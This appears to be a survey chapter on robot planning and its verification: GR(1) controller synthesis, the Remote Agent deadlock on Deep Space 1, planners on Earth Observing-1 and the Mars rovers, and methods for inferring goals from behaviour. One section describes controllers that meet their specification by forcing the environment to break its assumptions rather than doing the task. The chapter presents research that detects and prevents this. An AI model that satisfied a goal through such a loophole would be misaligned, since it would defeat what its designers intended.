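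The guarantee also depends on perfect sensors and on an environment that follows the assumptions. If the camera reports Nemo in region 9, or someone carries the robot elsewhere, the controller will most likely have no suitable next step, and the robot will stop. The controller handles every event its designer allowed for, but it has no planner to use when something else happens. Shakey's PLANEX would have checked whether a later part of its plan still applied.

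### When no controller exists

If the robot cannot win the game, the program reports that no controller exists, which alerts the designer to a fault in the specification before anyone runs the robot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found such a fault in their second example, in which a robot herds cats, dogs and mice through 35 regions to separate meeting points. Their original rules required the robot to herd any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat, and any cat unless it was already herding a mouse. If a dog and a cat appeared at the same moment, the robot had to herd both, which another rule forbade. The program produced no controller until they added a rule that dogs take precedence over cats.

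Even if the rules don't contradict each other, there may be no controller, because the robot has to move between two unconnected regions or because the environment can stop it. The environment can stop the delivery robot if its only route runs through the corridor, since a person could stand there forever. The designer can add the assumption that the corridor is free again and again, □◇free, which allows the robot to wait. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) reports that a lack of such assumptions is often the reason no controller exists, and gives a method for adding them automatically. But an assumption that makes the problem solvable may still be false. If people block the corridor for hours, the new controller still meets its specification but doesn't deliver the parcels.

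### Meeting the specification by breaking its assumptions

Assumptions about the environment also create a loophole. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a robot can satisfy "if the assumptions hold, the robot does its task" by making an assumption false instead of doing the task.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that existing software finds such solutions. In its example, two robots move in a maze with two rows of three cells and can change rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot has to visit the upper left and lower right corners again and again. The designer assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners, so it always leaves the middle eventually.

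A sensible controller would wait for the other robot to pass through the middle and reach its corner, then send its own robot through. Slugs, a widely used synthesis tool, instead produced a controller that waits until the other robot has moved to the upper row, then sends its own robot to the lower left corner and keeps it there forever. The other robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied. If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage, with the same result. In both cases, the controlled robot stops visiting its own corners.

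A sound synthesis program can produce a controller that meets its specification by forcing the environment to break the assumptions made about it, instead of by doing the task. The fault is in the goal, which is satisfied either way. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* gives designers a way to detect specifications that allow this and to find the parts responsible.

Majumdar and colleagues instead changed the synthesis method to require a *non-conflicting* controller, meaning that the environment can still fulfil its recurring assumptions from every point in the game. In the maze, their program produces the sensible controller. Adding another LTL condition could not have achieved this, because an LTL condition applies to one run at a time. A run in which the other robot never reaches its corner does not show whether that robot was blocked or could have gone there but didn't.

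In theory, the extra requirement adds little computing time. The usual method for GR(1) nests three calculations of the kind that finds winning states, and the new method nests four. With *d* nested calculations, the time grows as *n* to the power of *d*/2, rounded up to a whole number, where *n* is the number of states. Both methods therefore take time that grows as *n*², which improves on the cubic limit that Kress-Gazit and colleagues gave.

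A non-conflicting controller only has to keep the assumed behaviour possible, so it may still force the other robot to wait or take a detour. Klassen and colleagues would count this as a policy side effect if it ruined the other robot's existing policy. The requirement also protects only what the assumptions cover. The delivery robot would have to let people clear the corridor, but it could still stack parcels in front of a colleague's charger if the specification didn't mention the charger. *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026) also addresses the choice of assumptions, on which the controllers' guarantees depend in practice.

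## Planning in spacecraft and rovers, and how it was verified, 1999–2026

Planners suit spacecraft because nobody walks into their path and people on Earth cannot steer them from moment to moment. In May 1999, engineers gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA said was more than 96 million kilometres from Earth. At that distance, a radio message and its reply took over ten minutes. The program had run for more than 300 hours on the flight system's test equipment, but it froze within a day of taking control because of a fault in the code that carried out its plans.

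### A planner, an executive and a diagnoser

Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a list of commands with exact times. Remote Agent instead accepted goals, such as photographing certain asteroids during the next week while running the engine 90% of the time. Three programs turned these goals into commands: a planner, an executive that carried out the plan, and Livingstone, which diagnosed faults (Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*).

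The planner used *timelines*, one for each thing that changes, such as the camera, the engine or the direction the probe points. A timeline consists of stretches such as "camera on" or "pointing at Earth", and rules in the action model connect them. For example, a stretch for taking a picture must fall within one in which the camera points at the asteroid. The planner started with the goals, added the stretches that the rules required, and backtracked when they did not fit together. This let it plan activities that take time and overlap, which classical planning leaves out. Umbrico (2019), in *Timeline-Based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty*, traces the approach to HSTS, a planner of the early 1990s. Remote Agent's plans contained 15 to 25 activities for the executive, and the planner took 50 to 90 minutes to find each one, using about a quarter of the probe's slow processor.

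The executive treated each activity as a state to maintain for a set period. If the plan required a device to be on from noon to one o'clock and the device went off at half past twelve, the executive switched it on again. Shakey's PLANEX had also checked conditions while a plan was running, but only between actions.

Livingstone had a model of each component's normal and faulty modes. A switch, for example, could be on, off, stuck on, stuck off, or in an "unknown" mode that covered unforeseen failures. Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of modes that fitted the commands and the sensor readings. If the executive sent a command to switch off the camera and the sensor still showed it on, either the switch or the sensor might be faulty.

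Livingstone then used the same model to find the least demanding repair, sometimes without identifying the exact fault. If the probe turned off course because one of two thruster valves was stuck closed, switching control modes fixed the problem whichever valve was stuck. According to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the executive requested a new plan from the planner if a quick repair failed, and the software waited for help from Earth if the problem was too serious for that.

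### The experiment in flight

Deep Space 1 was due to visit an asteroid that July, so its managers limited what Remote Agent could do. Remote Agent's main goals were to run the ion engine for about 12 hours and to take the asteroid pictures that the navigation program requested. It also had to handle several faults, which the team simulated by feeding it false sensor readings. A single command from the ground could shut Remote Agent down.

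Remote Agent took control of the probe on Monday, 17 May. The team soon noticed that the planner was rejecting far more partial plans than it had in a rehearsal the day before, though it still found a correct plan. The file of asteroid goals on the probe turned out to differ from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, present this as evidence that the planner could handle late changes to its goals. It also shows that the team was mistaken for a while about which goals the probe was pursuing.

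A simulated fault then kept the camera switched on when the plan required it to be off. Repeated attempts to switch it off failed, so the executive abandoned the plan, and the planner produced a new one in which the camera stayed on.

At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team realised that the ion engine, which Remote Agent should have stopped, was still running. The software still responded to commands, so the team used it to collect information and then ended the experiment. By then, Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives.

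The fault was in two of the executive's *threads*, parts of a program that take turns using the processor. Each thread sometimes slept until it received a signal from the other. To avoid sleeping through a signal that had already arrived, a thread first compared a counter of signals with the last value it had seen. This order of events defeated the precaution:

| Step | First thread | Second thread |
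|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the counter, finds no new signal and decides to sleep | |
| 2 | | Sends a signal, which raises the counter |
| 3 | Goes to sleep without checking the counter again | |
| 4 | Waits for another signal | Waits for a signal from the first thread |

Neither thread could wake the other, a situation called a *deadlock*. This could happen only if the signal arrived in the brief gap between the comparison and the sleep, which it had not done in thousands of runs on the ground. The programmers could have prevented it with a *critical section*, which stops other threads from running during that gap. The plan was correct and the probe was healthy. Only one of the four conditions for relying on a plan failed, the condition that execution works as assumed.

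The team found the cause that afternoon and wrote a fix. The mission's managers decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it. They accepted a new six-hour experiment, which the team designed and tested overnight in about ten hours. The experiment ran on Friday with the faulty code still in place, and the deadlock did not recur.

A different problem did occur as the engine was about to start. A message with a sensor value got lost on its way to Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was wrong. Bernard and colleagues report that nobody had determined why the message was lost. The team had known that a lost message could cause this error, but had left the remedy, resending sensor values at regular intervals, out of the experiment. The error did no harm this time, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

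JPL's announcement, *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), accurately reports that Remote Agent met its objectives, which were to demonstrate a list of abilities in flight. These included making a plan on board, making another after a failure, and rejecting low-priority goals that could not be achieved. The two short runs, each with an unexpected fault, provide little evidence of how often Remote Agent would have failed on a longer mission.

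### The same mistake, found in 1997

Two years before the flight, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same mistake in another part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they examined the program with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker works through every possible order of events, including those that don't happen to occur during tests.

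SPIN could not read the executive's code, so the researchers rewrote about 3,000 lines of it as a simplified model of 500 lines. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took another week. The part they studied allowed tasks to reserve conditions they depended on, such as the camera being on. If a reserved condition failed, a monitoring thread had to stop the tasks that relied on it. One of the properties they checked was

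□(condition broken → ◇tasks informed)

SPIN found a run that violates this property. The monitoring thread compares its counters, detects no change and starts going to sleep. A condition then fails just before the thread is asleep, so the thread misses the signal and the tasks keep running. The researchers suggested adding a critical section to correct this error. The study found five errors in all, and the developers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed them.

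Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why their study did not prevent the deadlock in flight. They were evaluating a method and had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive, and after the study ended, programmers wrote the part that later failed. Checking one version of a program does not guarantee anything about code added later, even if the new code repeats a known mistake.

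After the deadlock, the researchers gave themselves a weekend to find its cause. They had the source code and knew only that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Some read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others wrote a simplified Java version of these lines and checked it with Java PathFinder, a tool they had developed since the first study. By Sunday it had found the deadlock. The exercise shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but people had first narrowed the search, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997.

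### Planners in regular use

Remote Agent ran for about two days, but the planning software on the satellite Earth Observing-1 operated from 2004 to 2017. According to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, it took more than 67,000 images and issued about three million commands. A planner on the ground produced the schedule and a planner on the satellite revised it. If the satellite's analysis of an image revealed something interesting, such as volcanic heat, the satellite could schedule another image itself. The planners controlled everything except changes of orbit.

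The satellite also responded to alerts from other satellites and instruments on the ground. More than 35% of the volcano images taken in response to these alerts showed active heat, over 100 times the rate for routine monitoring. This higher rate reflects good alerts as much as good planning, but the satellite could have taken few of these images if people had needed to rewrite its schedule each time.

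For the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, NASA ran the planner, a program called MAPGEN, on Earth. Scientists requested more observations each day than a rover had time or power for. MAPGEN fitted requests into a schedule, enforced the safety rules and left out low-priority requests that caused conflicts. Staff could adjust the result. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, a paper on the system, reports that MAPGEN was still in use after more than two years. SpaceNews reported that mission staff estimated that MAPGEN increased the scientific return by 20 to 40%. They had no rover working without MAPGEN for comparison.

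The Perseverance rover has had an onboard planner since October 2023. Before that, each activity had a fixed starting time with a generous margin in case the previous one ran late. If an activity finished early, the rover waited awake, which uses more energy than its power source supplies. The planner can start the next activity sooner or let the rover sleep, and it can begin heating an instrument later if the day is warmer than expected.

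Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that a modern phone has about 50 times the computing power of the Mars 2020 rover's processor. The planner therefore places activities in the schedule one by one and never moves one to make room for another. This keeps its running time predictable, usually under 30 seconds, and allowed its developers to prove that it always finishes. But it also makes the planner incomplete, meaning that it can leave out an activity that could have been scheduled. Suppose one activity can happen at any time and another only at noon. If the planner puts the first at noon, it leaves out the second, although a schedule could include both. Operators therefore have to account for the order in which the planner processes activities.

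Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports what the planner had done by 25 September 2025:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Martian days covered | 656 |
| Plans carried out | 384 |
| Times the planner revised the schedule | 10,688 |
| Activities carried out | 11,864 |
| Distance driven | 17.4 km |
| Rock cores collected | 8 |

Very few anomalies occurred, and none forced the operators to return to fixed starting times. The operators could also add optional activities, which the rover carried out only if it had energy to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, 96% of the optional activities succeeded, adding nearly 8% to the rover's other activities. Chien helped develop the planner, so the figures are not independent, but they cover a far longer period than Remote Agent's flight. The planner schedules the rover's activities, but people still choose them. However,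 *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a separate trial in which engineers used generative AI for the route analysis of two drives.

Removing the margins created a new risk. With fixed times, the gap before a drive protected it from delays, and no one had to state this protection as a requirement. The onboard planner can use up that gap, so a long activity might push the drive past its latest possible start. Operators now have to set a cutoff time for the earlier activity.

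### What different checks establish

Perseverance's developers could prove that their planner always finishes, but this does not show that its schedules will work. Other checks apply to the plan, to the program that carries it out, or to the program that decides what to do:

| Check | What it establishes | Which condition it supports | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | One plan reaches the goal in the model | Soundness, for that plan | The action model and the validator's code |
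| Validator with a proof of correctness | The same | Soundness, for that plan | The action model |
| Certificate that no plan exists | The planner was right to report failure | None of the four; it supports completeness | The action model |
| Model checking of an executive | No order of events causes certain errors | Execution, as far as it depends on software | The match between the checked model and the running code |
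| Model checking of a decision program | The agent's choices follow stated rules | The goal, as far as the rules express it | The agent's beliefs and the effects of its actions |

None of these checks shows that the action model is true.

A plan validator starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and applying its effects, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. This is usually quick, even for problems where finding a plan is hard. People can therefore safely use a planner that nobody has proved sound, as long as they discard the plans the validator rejects. But the validator would accept a plan for the door with the spring if the model omitted the spring.

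The validator may itself contain mistakes, especially if it has to handle actions that overlap in time. In 2018 Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich presented a validator for part of PDDL and proved in Isabelle that its answers are correct. Its users don't have to trust its programmers, but they still rely on whoever described the robot's actions to have done so accurately.

When a planner reports that no plan exists, a validator has nothing to check. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert proposed certificates for this case in 2017. In its basic form, a certificate describes a set of states that contains the initial state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of. If such a set exists, the goal is unreachable.

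For the robot that has enough charge for one trip but must fetch boxes from two distant rooms, the certificate can be the set of all states in which more boxes are missing than the robot has trips left. The starting state is in this set, with two boxes missing and one trip left. Fetching a box reduces both numbers by one, so the resulting state is also in the set. No goal state is in the set, because the goal requires no missing boxes and the number of trips left cannot be less than zero. This short description therefore rules out every plan without listing any of them. The proof assumes that nobody brings a charger, which could happen in a real building.

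### Checking the program that decides

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues at the University of Liverpool applied model checking to the part of an autonomous system that makes decisions. In their designs, this is often a belief-desire-intention program that receives sensor reports and chooses what to do. The model checker supplies every possible sequence of reports and examines how the program responds.

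In one project, they tested a program for an unmanned aircraft against some of the British Rules of the Air. One rule requires two aircraft that are approaching head-on to turn right. As a property of the program, it can take this form:

□(BEL(aircraft approaching head-on) → ◇turn right)

If the property holds, then whenever the program believes that another aircraft is approaching head-on, it will eventually command a right turn. The property does not guarantee that the sensors will detect the other aircraft, that the command will come by a given time, or that turning will prevent a collision. Engineers have to establish these points separately, by analysing the sensors and simulating or testing the flight. This division of work lets the model checker cover every case in the decision program without a full model of the aircraft's surroundings.

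The group's own checker, AJPF, is built on a later version of Java PathFinder. It checks the agent program itself, so nobody has to rewrite the program by hand as Havelund's group did. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) extended AJPF to export models to SPIN, which can make checking more efficient, and to PRISM, which can calculate probabilities. For example, given an estimate of how often a sensor misses an aircraft, PRISM can work out how likely the program is to respond correctly, though the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

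Any check also covers only what is in the model. Hofmann describes a factory robot whose camera can interfere with a light barrier on the machines it serves, so its designers might want to prove that the camera is off at certain times. They cannot do this if a lower-level program controls the camera and the action model omits the camera. Adding it to the model makes the proof possible, but also adds assumptions about the camera that could be false.

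### Testing and learning action models

An action model describes how actions affect the world, so engineers can test it only by comparing its predictions with observations. For the Earth Observing-1 satellite, the ground planner predicted the temperature of one instrument, and engineers could compare this with the measured temperature. NASA reports that an improved thermal model allowed the satellite to take images at a 33% higher rate. This improvement did not require a change to the search method.

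Remote Agent's problem reports also show how much effort went into the model. Of 233 reports about the planner, Bernard and colleagues classify about 45% as concerning the model and fewer than 10% as concerning the search program. People had written different parts of the model under different, unstated assumptions, and these parts interacted in unexpected ways. Even a small change needed so much checking that the team sometimes avoided a situation in flight rather than correct the model to handle it.

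For a long time, the team assumed in its tests that turns would take at most 20 minutes, although real turns could take over an hour. With longer turns, the planner sometimes failed to find a plan in time. A fault could also force the planner to start again at any second of the two-day experiment, which gave 172,800 possible starting times. The team identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. These tests revealed two more errors and indicated that the planner would fail for about 0.5% of starting times.

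Perseverance had already worked on Mars for about 500 Martian days when its team began the main tests of the planner. The team turned the rover's old schedules into test cases and had real data on temperatures, battery charge and how long activities took, so a planned series of randomised simulations became unnecessary. Reich and Chien note that those simulations would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing, when there were no such records.

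A planner can also use a range of durations instead of a single prediction. If a turn takes between 20 and 60 minutes, a plan to take a picture as soon as the turn ends works for every duration in the range, but a plan to start warming up the camera exactly ten minutes before the turn ends does not, because nobody knows in advance when the turn will end. Umbrico developed a planner that takes such differences into account while it searches, so its plans are more likely to survive delays. Even a plan that works for the whole range may fail if the turn takes 70 minutes.

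Programs can learn action models from records of what a robot has done. In 2017 Roni Stern and Brendan Juba described a cautious method for actions that always have the same effects. It treats a fact as a precondition of an action unless the records include a case where the action succeeded without it. If a robot has carried boxes through the door only when the hall light was on, the learned model requires the light to be on. This rules out some plans that would work, but every plan the model allows will succeed if the records contain all the relevant facts and the actions' effects never vary. That guarantee doesn't hold if the door sometimes swings shut unpredictably, or if the records leave out a relevant fact about the door's spring.

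### Monitoring a plan as it runs

*Runtime monitoring* checks a property while the system is operating, so it covers only that run. If the property requires something to happen, a monitor can detect a violation only if there is a time limit. It can catch a violation of "the engine stops within five minutes of the planned time", but not of "the engine eventually stops", because the engine could always stop later.

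The choice of what to monitor also matters. During the deadlock on Deep Space 1, Remote Agent's signals showed that the software was still running. The problem was visible in its effect on the probe, whose engine was on when it should have been off. The probe's ordinary software was another safeguard, since it could shut down Remote Agent and handle a fault itself. The team set Remote Agent to react at slightly lower thresholds so that it had a chance to respond first.

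A monitor can also reveal errors in the action model by comparing each action's predicted effects with sensor readings, but a mismatch can have other causes. If the model predicts that a door is open and the camera shows it closed, the handle may have slipped, the camera may be wrong, or the door may have a spring that the model omits. Repeating the action helps only in the first case. Livingstone could distinguish between the faults included in its model, but had only an "unknown" mode for anything else. When a sensor message was lost, it had no mismatch to detect.

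Like PLANEX, the monitor has to check before each step whether the rest of the plan can still work, which again requires a correct action model. Checking each action separately would miss the problem when the robot picks up the box in front of a closed door, because the pickup itself succeeds.

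## Judging from behaviour whether a system has a goal, 2009–2026

STRIPS stored Shakey's goal as a formula in the robot's memory, where anyone could read it. A neural network that has learned to control a robot contains only numbers, perhaps millions of them, with no labels to show which ones represent a goal, if any do. An engineer who cannot find the goal cannot check whether it is the one people wanted. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to work out from a system's behaviour whether it has a goal and, if so, what it is.

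### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. Someone who does this takes the *intentional stance*, treating the system as a rational agent and expecting it to act on its beliefs and desires. An observer can instead take the *physical stance* and predict the system's behaviour from the laws of physics and how it is built.

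*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, such as the network in the Go program AlphaGo that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description.

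### Recognising a goal by planning

If an observer already assumes that a robot has a goal, a planner can help to identify it. In *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), Ramírez and Geffner accepted a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it contained the observed actions in the order observed. This test rules out every goal as soon as the robot takes a detour. Their 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, instead assigns a probability to each candidate goal.

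For each candidate goal *G*, a planner solves two problems. It finds the cost *c*(*G*, *O*) of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions *O*, and the cost *c*(*G*, ¬*O*) of the cheapest plan that does not. The probability of observing *O* if the goal is *G* is then

P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + e^(β [*c*(*G*, *O*) − *c*(*G*, ¬*O*)]))

The constant β expresses how strongly the robot prefers efficient plans. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the observed behaviour given *G* by the prior probability of *G*, then divides the result by the sum of these products for all candidate goals.

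Suppose a robot turns left at a junction and could be going to the workshop or the kitchen. With β = 1, the calculation is:

| Goal | Cheapest plan with the left turn | Cheapest plan without it | Difference | P(left turn, given the goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Kitchen | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0.12 |

If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the workshop is the goal is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. With β = 0.1, which describes a robot whose choices depend only weakly on cost, the probability is only 0.55.

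An ordinary planner can solve both problems without changes to its program. Ramírez and Geffner give each observed action an extra effect, a fact that becomes true only if the action happens after the observed actions before it. Adding the last of these facts to the goal forces the planner to include all the observed actions in order, and adding its negation forces the planner to leave that sequence incomplete.

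They tested the method on a puzzle in which an agent builds a tower of six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. After seeing half of the actions, an observer with an optimal planner always had the right word among those rated most likely, though on average about two words tied. This took about 24 minutes per problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but the right word was among the most likely only 54% of the time. The agent always followed a shortest plan, which made its goal easier to recognise than if it had made unnecessary moves.

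The formula compares only the best plan of each kind. If four plans are equally good and one of them starts with a left turn, it gives the turn a probability of one half instead of one quarter. A more serious limitation is that the probabilities of the candidate goals always add up to 1. If a robot has no goal and drifts left because of a flat tyre, the method still gives the workshop a probability of 88%.

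A robot can also use this kind of reasoning to make itself easier to understand. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström have the robot choose a plan that best distinguishes its goal from others an observer might consider.

### Agent or device

To allow for systems without goals, Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's two stances into competing statistical explanations. A *device* follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. An *agent* usually takes the best action for some goal, with occasional mistakes. If *D* is the average probability that the device explanations give to the observed actions, and *A* is the average for the agent explanations, then

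P(agent | actions) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

This assumes that both kinds of system were equally likely at the start. They tried the method on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it could react only to its last move and the contents of the square ahead, whereas an agent could have the goal of reaching any one of the balloons.

| Behaviour | Favoured explanation | Approximate odds |
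|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the distant balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect route in the row above, because the distant balloon was hard to reach. The random walk is classified as a device only because the agent explanation predicts it slightly worse than the device explanation does, though both predict it badly.

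The result also depends on which explanations the observer considers. The triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another counted as a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals. The wall-follower might have been judged more likely to be an agent if the possible goals had included staying near the walls. The researchers accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

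*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so it cannot distinguish a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe from an agent that wants to stop the water. It also has trouble with very simple systems. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that attributing a goal to the system cannot shorten it.

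### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

Their main example is a mouse that stands on the middle one of three icy squares and can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. An experimenter can change the ice, the usual place of the cheese, or both, and let the mouse learn from repeated trials:

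| Where the mouse usually ends up | Where the cheese usually is | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| On the side it chose | Right | Right |
| On the side it chose | Left | Left |
| On the opposite side | Right | Left |
| On the opposite side | Left | Right |

In every row of the table, the best choice gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If the mouse switches sides as predicted in the table, its movement is a decision. To find out whether the mouse wants to be in a particular square or only wants the cheese, the experimenter can make finding the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position was only a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies all decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

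By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat most learned controllers the same way. Once training is over, the network no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do, so the agent is the whole training process.

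Shakey is a mixed case. It could not correct its own operators, so it would have kept choosing the same actions if someone had swapped the connections to its wheels. But STRIPS would have found different plans if someone had also edited the operators to match the new wiring.

The procedure fails when a person and a robot share a goal, because it groups decisions by the goal they serve. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that has the same goal as a person and helps them by observing their choices. The procedure merges the two into one agent.

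### Degrees of goal-directedness

A yes-or-no definition of having a goal cannot show that one robot pursues its goal more consistently than another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better an observer can predict its actions by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

The predictions come from a series of models with different levels of competence. Each model behaves as randomly as it can while achieving the goal as well as its level requires, so it assumes nothing about the system except the goal and the level. For a single decision with *k* options, the score is the highest value that any of these models achieves for

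average of ln(probability that the model gives to the action taken) − ln(1/*k*)

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

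A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on the score in such cases for readers who find this odd. A system that never fails can also score low. When the researchers enlarged the goal area in a small simulated world, the score for the best possible behaviour fell, because a less purposeful agent would also have reached the goal quite often.

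The score cannot always distinguish ends from means. Suppose a robot's actions today can affect tomorrow's delivery only through where it leaves the parcel tonight. MacDermott and colleagues proved that in such cases the robot scores at least as high for the parcel's position tonight as for the delivery. Kenton and colleagues' experiments could tell them apart by making the delivery independent of the parcel's position.

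The choice of which goals to test for affects the score even more. If the possible goals include "perform exactly these actions", every system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. If the observer leaves out the goal a system is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than as proof that the system has none.

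*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites both their work and Orseau's, and its title is more sceptical. In all these methods, the observer chooses the candidate goals and the variables. But two observers who make the same choices and use the same method on the same behaviour should get the same answer, so an engineer can still use the score to compare two controllers.

### Capable agents contain a model

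Brooks had argued that robots could do without a central model of the world. Many learned controllers seemed to support him, since they handle a wide range of tasks without any separate component that predicts what their actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can recover a model of its environment. The theorem assumes the following:

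- The environment has finitely many states. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability of each outcome never changes.
- The agent sees the complete state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice when the history and the goal are the same.
- A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, each to be met now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences.
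- For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Let *P* be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.7, goals have up to 101 subgoals and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

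The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two gambles. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes and closes again by itself. An experimenter tells the robot either to press a red button and then have the door open on at most *r* of the next ten pushes, or to press a green button and then have it open on more than *r*. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is pick the likelier alternative, and the first button it presses reveals its choice.

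| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Button that the best robot presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Green |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Green |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

The switch at *r* = 7 shows that seven is the middle value for ten pushes, so the door opens about 70% of the time. More pushes would give a finer estimate. A robot that makes mistakes may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. The experimenter obtains the whole model by repeating this for every action and state, without looking inside the robot.

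An agent that looks only one step ahead is an exception. To do as well as possible, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If pushing a door works better than pulling it, the robot pushes, whether pushing succeeds 90% of the time or 30%. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can't usefully narrow down the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

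They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What this means for robots without models

The theorem does not apply to Herbert, Brooks's can-collecting robot, because nobody could give Herbert a new goal. But at least in environments that meet its assumptions, the theorem contradicts the broader claim that an agent can become good at many long tasks without learning how its environment works.

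However, "model" has a weak meaning here. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices contain the information, but they point out that this does not show that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also contain a model in this sense, although running it involves no prediction. Brooks could accept this, since he objected to robots that reason from a stored description of the world.

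The theorem's assumptions also exclude dead ends, so it does not cover the kind of mistake that most requires looking ahead to avoid. In the task with the box and the door, for example, a robot that picks up the box too early can never return to its earlier state.

The theorem's error bound is also loose for rare events. If a door slams shut once in a thousand attempts, the same *n* and δ as before allow an error of almost 0.005, five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the door ever slams.

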